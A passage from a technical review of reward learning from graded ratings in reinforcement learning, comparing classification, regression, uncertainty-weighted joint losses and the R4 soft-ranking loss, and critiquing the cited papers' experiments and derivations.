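The classification loss uses rescaled returns, so it doesn't change if every reward doubles or, when segments have equal length, increases by the same constant. Regression fixes both the scale and the constant because it ties each grade to a particular return.

The scale of the rewards and any constant added to them can both affect the policy algorithm. SAC adds a bonus for acting randomly, and doubling the rewards halves the relative weight of that bonus. Adding a constant can change the task if episodes can end early, even though the rater never sees the constant. With grades from 0 to 4, most steps earn a positive reward, so the walker gains by staying on its feet. If the researcher numbers the same grades from -2 to 2, a clumsy walker can raise its return by falling over at once and ending the episode.

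A fixed scale also avoids the problem Luu and colleagues had with batches in which every rating was "bad". A segment's regression target doesn't depend on the other segments in the batch, so segments in an all-"bad" batch keep their low targets.

In exchange, regression penalizes differences in predicted return within a grade. The loss reaches zero only if every "good" segment has a predicted return of exactly 3. Even in the top grade, regression pulls a "very good" segment with a predicted return of 4.5 down to 4, whereas the classification loss pushes the best segments towards the end of the range. Some differences remain because the network scores single steps and can't fit every grade exactly. For example, a stumble that appears mostly in bad segments will still lower the predicted return of a good one.

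Data on language models suggest that equal grades hide differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators graded two responses to the same prompt from 0 to 4 and then said which they preferred. Among pairs with the same helpfulness grade, 45.5% still had a consistent preference. Part of that figure is probably due to chance, because annotators had to name a winner unless both responses were invalid. Three annotators choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and Wang and colleagues made agreement more likely by keeping the three most similar judgements out of as many as five.

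Studies that trained reward models on both ratings and comparisons disagree about how much is lost by using ratings. In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked the same annotators to score generated videos from 1 to 5 and to compare them in pairs. A model trained on the comparisons beat squared-error regression on the scores at every amount of data, which they attribute to equal scores hiding differences between videos. However, their test favoured the comparisons because it measured how well each model predicted further comparisons. *SoliReward* (2025), another video study, argues that such scores are noisy in borderline cases because preference is continuous while the scale is discrete.

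With text, regression did better than training on comparisons. Wang and colleagues' regression model scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a test of picking the better of two responses, against 92.7 for the best model they trained from scratch on comparisons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the experiment on the same data with many different starting models, and regression did better "by a large margin". One possible reason is that the comparison dataset leaves out pairs that annotators couldn't separate, while regression can learn from the grades of both responses. So grades do lose the differences between responses that share a grade, but that loss doesn't always outweigh the information they add.

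### Regression on human scores

Fitting rewards to scores for whole stretches of behaviour is older than rating-based reinforcement learning. *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (El Asri, Piot and colleagues, 2017) proposed having an expert score existing records, such as the logs of a system already in use. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the return is the same weighted sum of the features' totals, so ordinary linear regression can find the weights. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr, 2016) tackled a similar problem with a method that it found robust to scoring errors. It also proved that finding the policy whose behaviour would be most informative to score is strongly NP-hard, so practical methods have to approximate it.

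Random scoring errors tend to cancel out in a least-squares fit, but a rater's habit of scoring everything high does not. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*. Their annotators watched videos of a robot arm lifting and stacking objects, and drew a curve from 0 to 1 showing its progress at each moment. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute. The researchers then used the learned reward to label a large store of old robot experience, and trained the agent on it without further practice on the robot.

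Cabi and colleagues decided against regression for reward sketching, although sketches look like ideal regression targets. Annotators agreed about which moments within an episode were better, but not about the overall scale. The loss therefore compares frames only within an episode. If one frame's sketched value is more than 0.2 above another's, its predicted reward must be at least 0.1 higher. The only absolute reference point is success. Frames sketched above 0.85 must receive a predicted reward of at least 0.9, and frames sketched below 0.85 must receive at most 0.7. Cabi and colleagues also warn that sketching doesn't suit cyclic movements such as walking, where progress has no obvious curve.

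A single rater's scale can drift as well. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) studied recordings of 50 people giving agents continuous live feedback between -1 and 1 in three visual games. Nearly identical clips from different moments often received very different scores. An earlier method, GUIDE, fitted a reward model to the scores by regression. Pref-GUIDE instead converted the scores into comparisons between clips from the same five seconds, and treated two clips as tied if their scores differed by less than 5% of the range.

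The local comparisons produced better agents than regression in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, they produced slightly worse agents than regression in one game, Find Treasure. The clearest evidence of drift is that the agents got worse when Ji and Chen kept the same scores but dropped the five-second limit and compared clips from across the session.

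### When raters use different scales

Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, prove that keeping only each person's ranking and dropping the numbers discards useful information, even when people use different scales. They describe each rater by an unknown function that turns an item's true value into a score. An adversary may choose any such function, provided that it always gives a better item a higher score.

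In Wang and Shah's simplest case, there are two clips and two raters, and each rater scores one clip, chosen at random. Neither rater compares the clips, so there is no ranking to use. If one rater's scores are always higher than the other's, choosing the clip with the higher score always picks the lenient rater's clip, which is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

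A rule with some randomness is. It picks the clip with the higher score with a probability that grows with the gap d between the scores:

$$P(\text{pick the higher-scored clip})=\frac{1+w(d)}{2},\qquad \text{for example } w(d)=\frac{d}{1+d}$$

Suppose the clips' true values are 0.8 and 0.3, and one rater reports true values while the other adds 1. If the lenient rater rates the better clip, the scores are 1.8 and 0.3, and the rule picks the better clip with probability 0.8. If the lenient rater rates the worse clip, the scores are 0.8 and 1.3, and the probability is 0.33. The average is 0.57. The gap between the scores is always wider when they rank the clips correctly, because leniency then adds to the real difference rather than having to overcome it.

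When half the raters score one clip and half score the other, comparing the average or median scores can't guarantee better odds than a coin toss, however many raters there are. Pairing up the scores, applying the randomised rule to each pair and taking a majority vote does guarantee better odds. Wang and Shah extend the result to ranking many items when each rater scores two of them. If every true ranking is equally likely, their score-based method beats any method that uses only the raters' rankings.

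This supports regression less than it may seem to, because a squared-error fit to pooled grades predicts their average, and averages are among the statistics that can fail. The protection also lowers accuracy when both raters report true values. In Wang and Shah's simulation, the randomised rule was right about 62% of the time in that case, while trusting the higher score is always right. With one biased rater, the randomised rule was right about 55% of the time.

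Some of the conditions are hard to meet when people grade an agent's behaviour. The proof requires clips to be assigned to raters at random. If one person grades the early clips and a more lenient person grades the late ones, the agent can appear to improve when only the rater has changed. With only a few grades, a rater can also give the same grade to two clips of different quality, and then the rule may do no better than chance. Wang and Shah had careful work such as peer review in mind, not quick tasks in which a person's scores may contradict their own ranking. The rapid grading in White and colleagues' user study is closer to these quick tasks.

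Assuming more about the raters allows a larger correction. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) models each person's score as a straight-line function of a shared reward, with a separate slope and offset for each person. Each line is fitted to that person's scores but pulled toward the average line, more strongly when the person has given few scores. On PRISM, a dataset in which people scored language-model responses from 0 to 100, this reduced the typical prediction error for 1,394 raters, but only from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Most of the gain came from the offsets, so the main correctable difference was how high people scored in general.

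Kharyal and colleagues avoided the problem in their user study by training separate reward models for each participant. Differences in scale between people then can't distort the fit, but each model has only one person's 100 ratings to learn from.

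## Combining the two losses and setting their weights

Wu and colleagues train one reward model on both the classification and regression losses. They use each grade twice, as a class and as a numerical target, and the model learns the weights of the losses through two extra parameters. Their experiments give some support for using both losses, but much less for learning the weights.

### Do raters both sort and measure?

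Wu and colleagues base the method on the assumption that a rater both chooses a category and judges how far the segment lies from an internal quality threshold, and that the balance between these two activities varies. They cite no research on human judgement to support this assumption and collected no grades from people.

Even if the assumption is true, it isn't clear that two losses are needed. A rater who measures quality and then checks which thresholds it passes is following a single process, which White and colleagues' classification model already describes. The predicted return is the measurement, and the class boundaries are the thresholds. Wu and colleagues themselves call the process "a form of ordinal regression", which is the statistical name for models of this kind.

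Two losses would be more natural if the rater supplied two pieces of information, such as a grade and a separate score. Here the rater gives only a grade, and a formula converts it into the regression target. Some evidence also suggests that people are poor at assigning scores. For example, Cabi and colleagues' annotators disagreed over scale.

Researchers could test the premise on human grades by fitting three reward models, one with each loss alone and one with both, and seeing which best predicts held-out grades. Simulated ratings can't settle whether the premise holds, because they involve no human judgement.

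### What the learned weights do

Write L_c for the cross-entropy loss and L_r for the regression loss. The joint loss is

$$J = \frac{L_c}{2\lambda_c^2} + \ln\lambda_c + \frac{L_r}{2\lambda_r^2} + \ln\lambda_r$$

Training adjusts λ_c and λ_r along with the reward model. A large λ reduces the weight of its loss. The logarithms keep training from making both λs so large that the data have little effect.

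The formula comes from Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*. They trained one network to label every pixel in a street photograph, separate individual objects and estimate depth. In their derivation, λ² is the amount of noise in a task's labels, so a task with noisier labels gets less weight.

To see what the weights do in practice, hold a loss L fixed and find the best λ for it:

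$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\left(\frac{L}{2\lambda^2}+\ln\lambda\right) = -\frac{L}{\lambda^3}+\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

This is zero when λ² = L. The weight on the loss is then 1/(2L), and the weighted loss is ½ whatever L is. Putting these values back into the joint loss gives

$$\min_{\lambda_c,\lambda_r} J = 1+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln L_c+\ln L_r\right)$$

As long as the λ's adjust as fast as the losses change, training therefore minimises half the sum of the logs of the two losses, which is equivalent to minimising their product.

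Suppose the classification loss is 0.5 and the regression loss is 4. The best values of λ² are 0.5 and 4, so the weights are 1 and 0.125. Cutting either loss by 10% then lowers the joint loss by about 0.05. With fixed weights of 0.5 each, a 10% cut would lower the total by 0.2 for the regression loss but only 0.025 for the classification loss.

The units of a loss therefore don't matter. If the regression loss were 100 times larger, its best weight would be 100 times smaller, and the joint loss would change only by a constant. This helps because the two losses have no common unit. As Wu and colleagues write them, one is a sum over all rated segments and the other covers a single segment.

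That result holds only once the λ's have reached their best values, which may take a long time. In *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, Subedi (2026) multiplied losses by up to 1,000 in a synthetic test. The score of Kendall and colleagues' method fell from 0.780 to 0.637, though in theory it should not have changed. In *Investigating Uncertainty Weighting for Multi-Task Learning*, Kirchdorfer, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) started the weights from two different sets of values, and the two runs took about a quarter of the training time to converge. Wu and colleagues don't report their starting or final weights, so readers can't tell which loss dominated their reward models.

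Another consequence is that the loss the network already fits best gets the most weight. In the example, classification has eight times the weight of regression because its loss is eight times smaller. Wu and colleagues describe the λ's as the model's confidence in each component, but this confidence reflects only low training error, not the quality of the objective.

Suppose a bug replaced every regression target with the angle of the walker's left knee, summed over the segment. The knee angle is part of the state, so the network could fit these targets almost perfectly. At a regression loss of 0.0001, the best weight for that loss would be 5,000. Nearly all the weight would go to a term that has nothing to do with walking, and the agent would learn to move its knee.

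The two losses also have different lower limits. With five equally common grades and k = 30, the classification loss can't go much below 0.3 per segment, even if every segment is in the right class, because the model assumes that the rater is somewhat inconsistent. Its weight therefore stays below about 2. The regression loss can approach zero, so its weight has no upper limit. With only two grades, the classification loss can also approach zero. The balance between the losses thus depends on k and the number of grades, neither of which reflects whether a rater is sorting or measuring.

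This could undo one of the benefits of combining the losses. If the network fits the logarithmic targets exactly, the classification model gives a "very good" segment a 41% probability of being "very good" and a 37% probability of being "good". The classification loss would then push the top grades further apart, which would help the agent. But with the regression loss near zero, that push would have almost no effect.

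### How well the derivation fits ratings

Kendall and colleagues derive the weights from a probability model, and Wu and colleagues say their joint loss follows from the same model. Ratings fit that model poorly.

Kendall and colleagues' λ² measures noise in the labels that more data can't remove. A simulated rater that applies fixed thresholds has no such noise, so the λ's in Wu and colleagues' experiments can reflect only how badly the network fits. Even when the labels are noisy, it is easy to confuse that noise with poor fit. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained networks on a simple function with a known amount of noise, and the learned estimates of the noise were far off when the dataset or the network was small.

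The model also assumes that the errors in different labels are independent. Kirchdorfer and colleagues criticise this assumption for tasks that overlap, such as estimating the depth of a surface and the direction it faces. With ratings, the two tasks overlap completely because the class determines the regression target, so the joint loss counts a single grade as two independent observations.

The printed formula also differs from its source. Kendall and colleagues weight a squared error by 1/(2σ²) but a cross-entropy loss by 1/σ², where σ is their symbol for λ. Wu and colleagues use the factor of ½ for both. The difference is harmless because the learned parameter adjusts to offset it. Under Kendall and colleagues' version, the best value is σ² = 2L, which gives a weight of 1/(2L), the same as before. LibMTL, a software library for multi-task learning, also applies the ½ to every loss.

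Kendall and colleagues' derivation takes a shortcut. For classification, their model divides each class's score by σ² before the softmax. In the rating model, every score is proportional to k, so dividing by σ² is the same as replacing k with k/σ². Following the derivation literally would therefore mean learning k, and with it the rater's consistency.

Kendall and colleagues replaced this with a simple weight on the loss, using an approximation that is exact only when σ = 1. Wu and colleagues do the same and leave k at 30. The error can be small. For example, with five classes of equal width and σ² = 0.6, the best value for a classification loss of 0.3, the weighted loss has a gradient of 5.0 for a segment with grade 1 at x = 0.35, while the exact model, with k = 50, has a gradient of 4.6. But the shortcut doesn't estimate the rater's consistency from the grades, as learning k would. Learning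 k would make most sense with human raters, because with a perfectly consistent simulated rater, k would keep growing once every segment was in the right class.

### The experiment

Wu and colleagues presented the method as a poster at a 2025 workshop on models of human feedback. They tested it on six simulated control tasks. The simplest is balancing a pole on a cart, where the state has 5 numbers and the action has 1. The most complex is Quadruped, a four-legged robot whose state has 78 numbers and whose action has 12. Walker, HalfCheetah, Finger-spin and Ball-in-cup are in between.

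For each task and each rating scale, from two grades to six, the agent trained with PPO for 4 million steps on a reward model fitted to 2,000 ratings. The results are averages over 10 runs. All the ratings were simulated, although the paper's title includes the words "human ratings".

The main comparisons were with White and colleagues' method, which uses the classification loss alone, and with PPO trained on the environment reward. Wu and colleagues report that the joint loss consistently beat White and colleagues' method. They also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time, with these versions:

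| Version | Weight on classification | Weight on regression |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | Learned | Learned |
| Equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Classification only | Learned | None |
| Regression only | None | Learned |

The full method did best in most cases. The exceptions named in the paper are on Cartpole-balance and Walker, with two and four grades, where equal weights or regression alone did slightly better. The paper calls these differences minimal. Equal weights generally did better than either loss alone.

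The last result is the best evidence for combining the losses, because it doesn't depend on how the weights are learned. The two single-loss versions are fair comparisons for this purpose, although they keep a learned λ. With only one loss, λ only scales the updates, and common optimisers cancel most of that effect.

The evidence that learning the weights matters is weaker. Wu and colleagues conclude that it is "critical for achieving optimal performance", but they compare it with only one fixed setting, a weight of 0.5 for each loss. Equal weights don't give the losses equal influence when their units differ. If the five grades are equally common, a reward model that predicts 0 for every segment has a regression loss of about 13, while giving each grade equal probability produces a classification loss of 1.6. With equal weights, early training would mostly reduce the regression loss. A fixed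 ratio that favoured classification might have performed as well as the learned weights.

### Learned weights against well-chosen fixed weights

Kendall and colleagues found that learned weights worked better than fixed ones. Their network labelled street scenes with an accuracy score of 63.4% with learned weights, 62.8% with approximately optimal weights from a grid search, and 50.1% with equal weights. Learned weights also gave the lowest errors on the other two tasks, and equal weights gave the highest. They suggested that the grid search did worse because its grid was too coarse and because the best weights change during training.

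Later studies in computer vision mostly find the opposite. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) compared learned weights with the best of 20 fixed settings on three datasets of street, driving and indoor scenes. Kirchdorfer and colleagues used two of these datasets with four network designs each and, for most comparisons, tuned the learning rate separately for each method. *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (Gama and Grassi, 2025) used images of two overlapping handwritten digits and a network that had to classify one digit and redraw the other.

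The table shows the average change in performance, in percent, compared with training a separate network for each task. Positive numbers are better.

| Study | Dataset and network | Equal weights | Well-chosen fixed weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | NuScenes | -1.1 | 0.4 | -1.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Cityscapes | -10.6 | 1.4 | -5.7 |
| Yang and colleagues | NYUv2 | -1.0 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
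| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | Cityscapes, SegNet | -59.9 | -1.9 | -9.0 |
| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | Cityscapes, ResNet-50 | -5.3 | -2.1 | -0.5 |
| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | Cityscapes, ResNet-101 | -7.0 | -4.8 | -1.8 |
| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | Cityscapes, MTAN | -17.8 | 0.7 | -7.2 |
| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | NYUv2, SegNet | -4.6 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | NYUv2, ResNet-50 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 7.2 |
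| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | NYUv2, ResNet-101 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Kirchdorfer and colleagues | NYUv2, MTAN | -7.0 | 1.5 | -1.6 |
| Gama and Grassi | Overlapping digits | -9.0 | -3.3 | -13.7 |

Learned weights beat equal weights in eleven of the twelve rows, though sometimes barely, but lost to fixed weights in ten. The other two rows are both on Cityscapes, where results with fixed weights varied a lot between runs. Yang and colleagues' results make fixed weights look somewhat better than they are, because the best of 20 attempts benefits from luck. Even so, beating equal weights, as Wu and colleagues' method mostly did, is an easy standard to meet.

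Gama and Grassi's digit experiment is the closest match to ratings, since it combines a classification loss with a loss for predicting numbers. Learned weights did worse there than equal weights. With learned weights, the network was 1.1% worse at classification and 26.3% worse at redrawing the digits than networks trained for each task alone. Inverse weighting would produce this pattern if the classification loss fell quickly and dominated training. Gama and Grassi took their fixed weights from the values another balancing method had settled on, rather than searching for them. Training with those weights from the start recovered most of the lost performance.

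Other recent results are mixed. *TRINITY* (2026), a benchmark for finding highlights in videos, reports that equal weights beat learned ones and that tuning by hand made little difference. In Subedi's test on indoor scenes, learned weights did slightly better than fixed ones overall, with better depth estimates but worse labelling. *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning* (2025) instead set weights automatically from the size of each task's gradients. The weights were close to those from a grid search and performed similarly.

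Overfitting is a particular concern for reward models because they often have only a few thousand ratings to learn from. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of faces. With learned loss weights, its performance on validation data peaked after about 6 of 100 epochs, and equal weights did better. The training loss for most attributes fell almost to zero, which increased the weight on attributes the network had already memorised. If a reward model memorised its 2,000 regression targets, the learned weight on its regression loss would increase in the same way.

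None of these studies trained a reward model, so they don't show that Wu and colleagues' weights were poor. Learned weights also don't have to be tuned by hand, which matters more for ratings than for photographs. Tuning fixed weights requires a way to tell which setting is best, and in a task without a reward, nobody can look up the agent's score. Choosing the weights by environment reward would give the method information it isn't supposed to have.

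Researchers could use the ratings themselves to set the weights. With two losses, they essentially have to choose only the ratio between the weights. They could hold back a few hundred rated segments, fit a reward model at each of several ratios, and keep the ratio whose model best predicts the order of the held-back grades. This needs no extra training of the agent, which is the compute-intensive part.

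### Weights set by hand

Several of the same researchers set weights by hand in *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*. Their method keeps White and colleagues' reward model, which is fitted with the classification loss alone. It uses the grades again when training the policy, pushing the agent away from behaviour that received low grades.

The program first sorts the rated segments by grade. For every grade except the highest, it summarises the states and actions in those segments with a multivariate Gaussian distribution, which describes their averages and how they vary together. It does the same for the agent's current behaviour, then calculates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between each grade's distribution and the agent's, which measures how much the two differ. The policy's objective combines the predicted reward with one KL term for each of these grades.

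The weights on these terms are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, starting with the lowest grade, so the agent should move furthest from its worst behaviour. The paper uses the same weights for all six tasks and leaves open how to choose them. The same weight may have different effects on different tasks, because the KL divergence tends to grow with the number of features. Each step has 6 features in Cartpole-balance and 90 in Quadruped.

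Kendall and colleagues' formula wouldn't solve this because it applies only to positive losses that are being minimized, and here the goal is to increase the divergence.

The experiments covered the same six tasks with three to six grades and 10 runs per setting. The pseudocode has people rating the segments, but the paper describes no participants. Each method had 240 runs, so a program probably computed the grades. The table shows the average return without and with the extra terms.

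| Task | 3 grades | 4 grades | 5 grades | 6 grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 342 → 395 | 403 → 418 | 350 → 429 | 307 → 382 |
| Ball-in-cup | 706 → 856 | 789 → 861 | 698 → 791 | 829 → 874 |
| Finger-spin | 531 → 519 | 512 → 579 | 558 → 635 | 560 → 646 |
| HalfCheetah | 163 → 261 | 239 → 337 | 205 → 297 | 235 → 304 |
| Walker | 633 → 724 | 606 → 742 | 723 → 754 | 798 → 825 |
| Quadruped | 454 → 420 | 308 → 477 | 228 → 742 | 200 → 307 |

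Returns rose in 22 of the 24 settings. The largest gain by far, 226%, is for Quadruped with five grades, but it probably comes from a copying error. The result for that setting, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the one for Walker with four grades, and it is close to the other Walker results but far above the other Quadruped results.

Most of the other gains are small compared with the variation between runs. The difference is more than twice its standard error in only four settings, and two of those contain the duplicated number. Still, 22 improvements out of 24 is some evidence that the method helps, since chance alone would rarely produce so many.

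The printed objective seems to contradict the method's purpose, which makes it less clear what the method does. The formula subtracts the weighted KL divergences from the predicted reward, and the algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase the result. A smaller divergence gives a higher result, so the agent would learn to resemble its low-rated behaviour, especially the worst.

The printed formula for the KL divergence also has a sign error, which partly cancels this one. For two distributions with the same spread and averages two standard deviations apart, the divergence should be 2, but the printed formula gives -2, and a KL divergence can't be negative. Subtracting this negative number rewards the agent for moving its average behaviour away from the low-rated segments, as intended. However, the terms for spread have the usual signs, so the agent would still learn to match how much the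 low-rated behaviour varies. The improved returns suggest that the code doesn't simply train agents to imitate their failures, but it's unclear from the paper which version produced the results.

The hand-set weights also make it harder to compare rating scales. Both declines, on Finger-spin and Quadruped, came with three grades. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the coarse scale, which groups very different segments together. But the weight on the second-best grade is also different, at 0.5 with three grades and 0.06 with six, so with three grades the method pushes the agent about eight times as hard away from behaviour that was nearly good enough. Rerunning the three-grade experiment with a weight of 0.06 on the middle grade would help separate the two explanations.

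## Ratings as a ranking: learning only the order

Regression has to assume how far apart the grades are. Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), which Kharyal and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, avoids this assumption by using only the order of the grades. R4 beat White and colleagues' method in most tests, with both human and simulated ratings. The paper has less evidence that the ranking loss caused the improvement, and none that ranking works better than regression.

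### One segment per grade

Each step of training the reward model works as follows.

1. The program draws one rated segment at random from each grade. With five grades it draws five segments, and their grades give the correct order.
2. The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and the program adds these up into a predicted return for each segment.
3. A ranking function turns the returns into ranks, from 0 for the lowest to n-1 for the highest.
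4. The loss is the average squared difference between rank and grade.

Writing ρ(σ) for the rank of a segment and c(σ) for its grade, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\rho(\sigma_i)-c(\sigma_i)\big)^2$$

Kharyal and colleagues give an example with three segments, numbering the grades and ranks from 1. The segments have grades 2, 3 and 1, but the model ranks them 1, 3 and 2. It places the best segment correctly but swaps the other two. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

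Two segments with the same grade never appear in the same draw, so the loss never compares them. Unlike White and colleagues' loss, it does not pull segments towards the middle of their class. A single draw gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, so the program averages the estimates from 64 draws for each update.

### Soft ranks

Ordinary ranks can't train a neural network. If a segment's predicted return rises slightly, its rank usually stays the same, so the gradient is zero. When the return passes that of another segment, the rank jumps and the gradient doesn't exist. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which are designed to change gradually (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020, *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*).

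Their method divides the returns by a softness parameter ε and looks for the closest point in the permutahedron, the set of all weighted averages of the possible rankings. The result has a simple form. If neighbouring returns are all at least ε apart, every segment gets its exact rank. Segments whose returns are too close together form a group and share out the group's ranks according to their returns:

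$$\rho(\sigma)=\bar\rho+\frac{\hat R(\sigma)-\bar R}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ρ̄ is the group's average rank and R̄ is its average predicted return. The table applies this to the three segments from the example, with ε = 1, the value Kharyal and colleagues used in their main experiments.

| Predicted returns of the segments with grades 2, 3, 1 | Soft ranks | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 3.0, 1.7 | 1, 3, 2 | 0.67 | Zero |
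| 0.2, 3.0, 0.6 | 1.3, 3, 1.7 | 0.33 | Not zero |
| 0.6, 3.0, 0.2 | 1.7, 3, 1.3 | 0.06 | Not zero |
| 1.7, 3.0, 0.2 | 2, 3, 1 | 0 | Zero |

Training should stop in the last row, which is the goal, but it also stops in the first row, which has the ranks from the paper's own example. The order there is wrong and the loss is high, yet a small change in the returns doesn't alter the ranks, so the gradient is zero. The loss can correct a mistake only while the returns involved are close together or other segments in the draw fill the gap between them.

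R4 probably avoids this trap most of the time. A new network tends to predict similar returns for all segments, and a penalty on large predicted rewards keeps the returns from drifting far apart. Some of the 64 draws may also contain segments whose predicted returns fall inside a gap. On Inverted Double Pendulum, a balancing task, 83% of the runs with ε between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

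An older kind of soft rank compares every pair of segments with a smooth step function, so its gradient never reaches exactly zero. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of segments. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026), an account of several soft ranking methods, describes this as a bottleneck for long lists. R4 never ranks more than 17 segments at once in these experiments, so the extra comparisons would be manageable.

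### A close relative of regression

R4 has more in common with regression than its name for the loss, "ranking mean squared error", suggests. Early in training, all the returns in a draw may lie less than ε apart from their neighbours. They then form a single group, and the loss becomes

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\frac{\hat R(\sigma_i)-\bar R}{\varepsilon}-\big(c(\sigma_i)-\bar c\big)\right)^2$$

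where c̄ is the average grade in the draw. This is squared-error regression on the grades, with equal steps of ε between them, except that the model may add any constant to the returns. The difference from regression appears once the returns have spread out. Plain regression pulls a "good" segment and a "very good" one back together if their returns are 5 apart, while R4 leaves them alone. For R4, a gap of ε between neighbouring grades is roughly a minimum, whereas for regression it is a target.

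Blondel and colleagues had already used the squared difference between soft ranks and target ranks as a loss, for predicting how a set of labels should be ordered. They compared linear models trained this way with the same models without the ranking step, which amounts to regression on the ranks. The predicted order was better with soft ranks on 15 of 21 datasets, about the same on 4 and worse on 2. The gains in rank correlation were mostly between 0.01 and 0.07. This is some evidence that the ranking step helps, although the data did not involve behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues did not include regression among their baselines.

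### What the theorem says

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's loss has the right solutions under four assumptions.

- The rater has a fixed reward function in mind, and it determines the return of every segment without any randomness.
- The rater divides the range of returns into intervals, one per grade, and grades every segment accordingly. The intervals can have any widths, but the rater never makes a mistake.
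- The reward model can represent the rater's reward function.
- The ranking function gives exact ranks.

A reward function is admissible here if the model can represent it and it gives every segment a higher return than any segment with a lower grade. According to the theorem, a reward function has the lowest possible loss exactly when it is admissible. The paper calls the set of lowest-loss functions complete because it contains every admissible function, and minimal because it contains no others.

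If a reward function is admissible, it puts every draw in the right order, so each rank equals the grade and the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero, each rank equals the grade in every draw, so the function puts all the grades in the right order.

The rater's own reward function is admissible by assumption, so it is always among R4's solutions, but it isn't always among the solutions for White and colleagues' loss. If the true returns within a middle grade are spread out, a reward function that moves them towards one point in that grade has a lower loss than the true one.

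The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. First, it would hold for any loss that is zero only when the order is right, including a count of the pairs in the wrong order, so it isn't a reason to prefer squared differences of ranks. Second, R4 allows the true reward function but doesn't favour it over any other admissible one, and the ratings contain no information about differences within a grade.

Assuming exact ranks is also awkward for a method that learns by gradient, because the gradient is zero wherever the ranks are exact. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a gradient-free optimiser could work with ordinary ranks. Their evidence that exact ranks are achievable is sample outputs for ten random numbers between 0 and 100, with ε = 0.065. If those numbers were predicted returns, the reward model couldn't learn from them.

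A second theorem therefore allows each soft rank to be off by up to δ. If the order is right, the loss is at most δ². The smallest loss with a wrong order comes from swapping two neighbours, each of which then has an error of at least 1 - δ, so the loss is 2(1 - δ)²/n. A threshold of δ² separates right from wrong orders if

$$\frac{2(1-\delta)^2}{n}>\delta^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta<\frac{\sqrt{2n}-2}{n-2}$$

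The allowed error in each rank is 0.45 for three grades, 0.39 for five and 0.26 for seventeen. When returns are close together, the error easily exceeds this limit. For example, if two segments have returns 0.2 apart and ε is 1, each rank is off by 0.4, which is more than the 0.39 allowed for five grades.

The threshold also has to apply to each draw separately. If one of 50 "good" segments is wrongly ranked above one of 50 "very good" segments, only one draw in 2,500 contains both, so the average loss, which training lowers, could be far below δ² despite the mistake.

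### What the order leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions remain possible when a learner has unlimited feedback of a given kind. Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. But the paper concludes that even a perfect ranking of behaviour isn't enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance events, because it doesn't show how much better one behaviour is than another.

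In the earlier choice between steady walking and risky running, the five grades were worth 0, 1, 5, 9 and 10 to the rater. R4's loss is zero whether the model learns those values, which make the agent walk, or 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which make it run. The penalty on large rewards favours the smaller numbers, so R4 probably often learns nearly equal steps between grades, as regression does.

The same problem arises without chance events, because an episode usually contains many segments. Suppose one episode has five "good" segments and another has four "very good" ones and a "bad" one. Ignoring discounting, the first is worth more to the rater, by 45 to 41, but if the ratings were equally spaced, the second would be worth more, by 17 to 15. A ranking of single segments therefore doesn't determine which episode is better.

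Raters' mistakes can provide information about how much better one segment is than another. Skalse and colleagues analysed noisy comparisons in which people choose the worse segment more often when the two are close in value. With unlimited data, the error rate for each pair gives the size of the difference, and these differences determine the reward for everything that can happen in the environment. This works only if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. R4's theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes, which rules out this source of information.

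Real raters contradict themselves. If someone gives a segment a 1 and later gives the same segment a 3, no reward function is admissible, and the theorem no longer applies. Kharyal and colleagues argue that the expected loss for such a segment is lowest when its rank equals its average grade. They conclude that R4 still learns the right order if better segments get better grades on average, even if many individual grades are wrong. They acknowledge that this argument does not account for how segments are chosen. The program chooses them by the grades they received, so mistaken grades also affect which segments are drawn together.

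### Tests on fixed data

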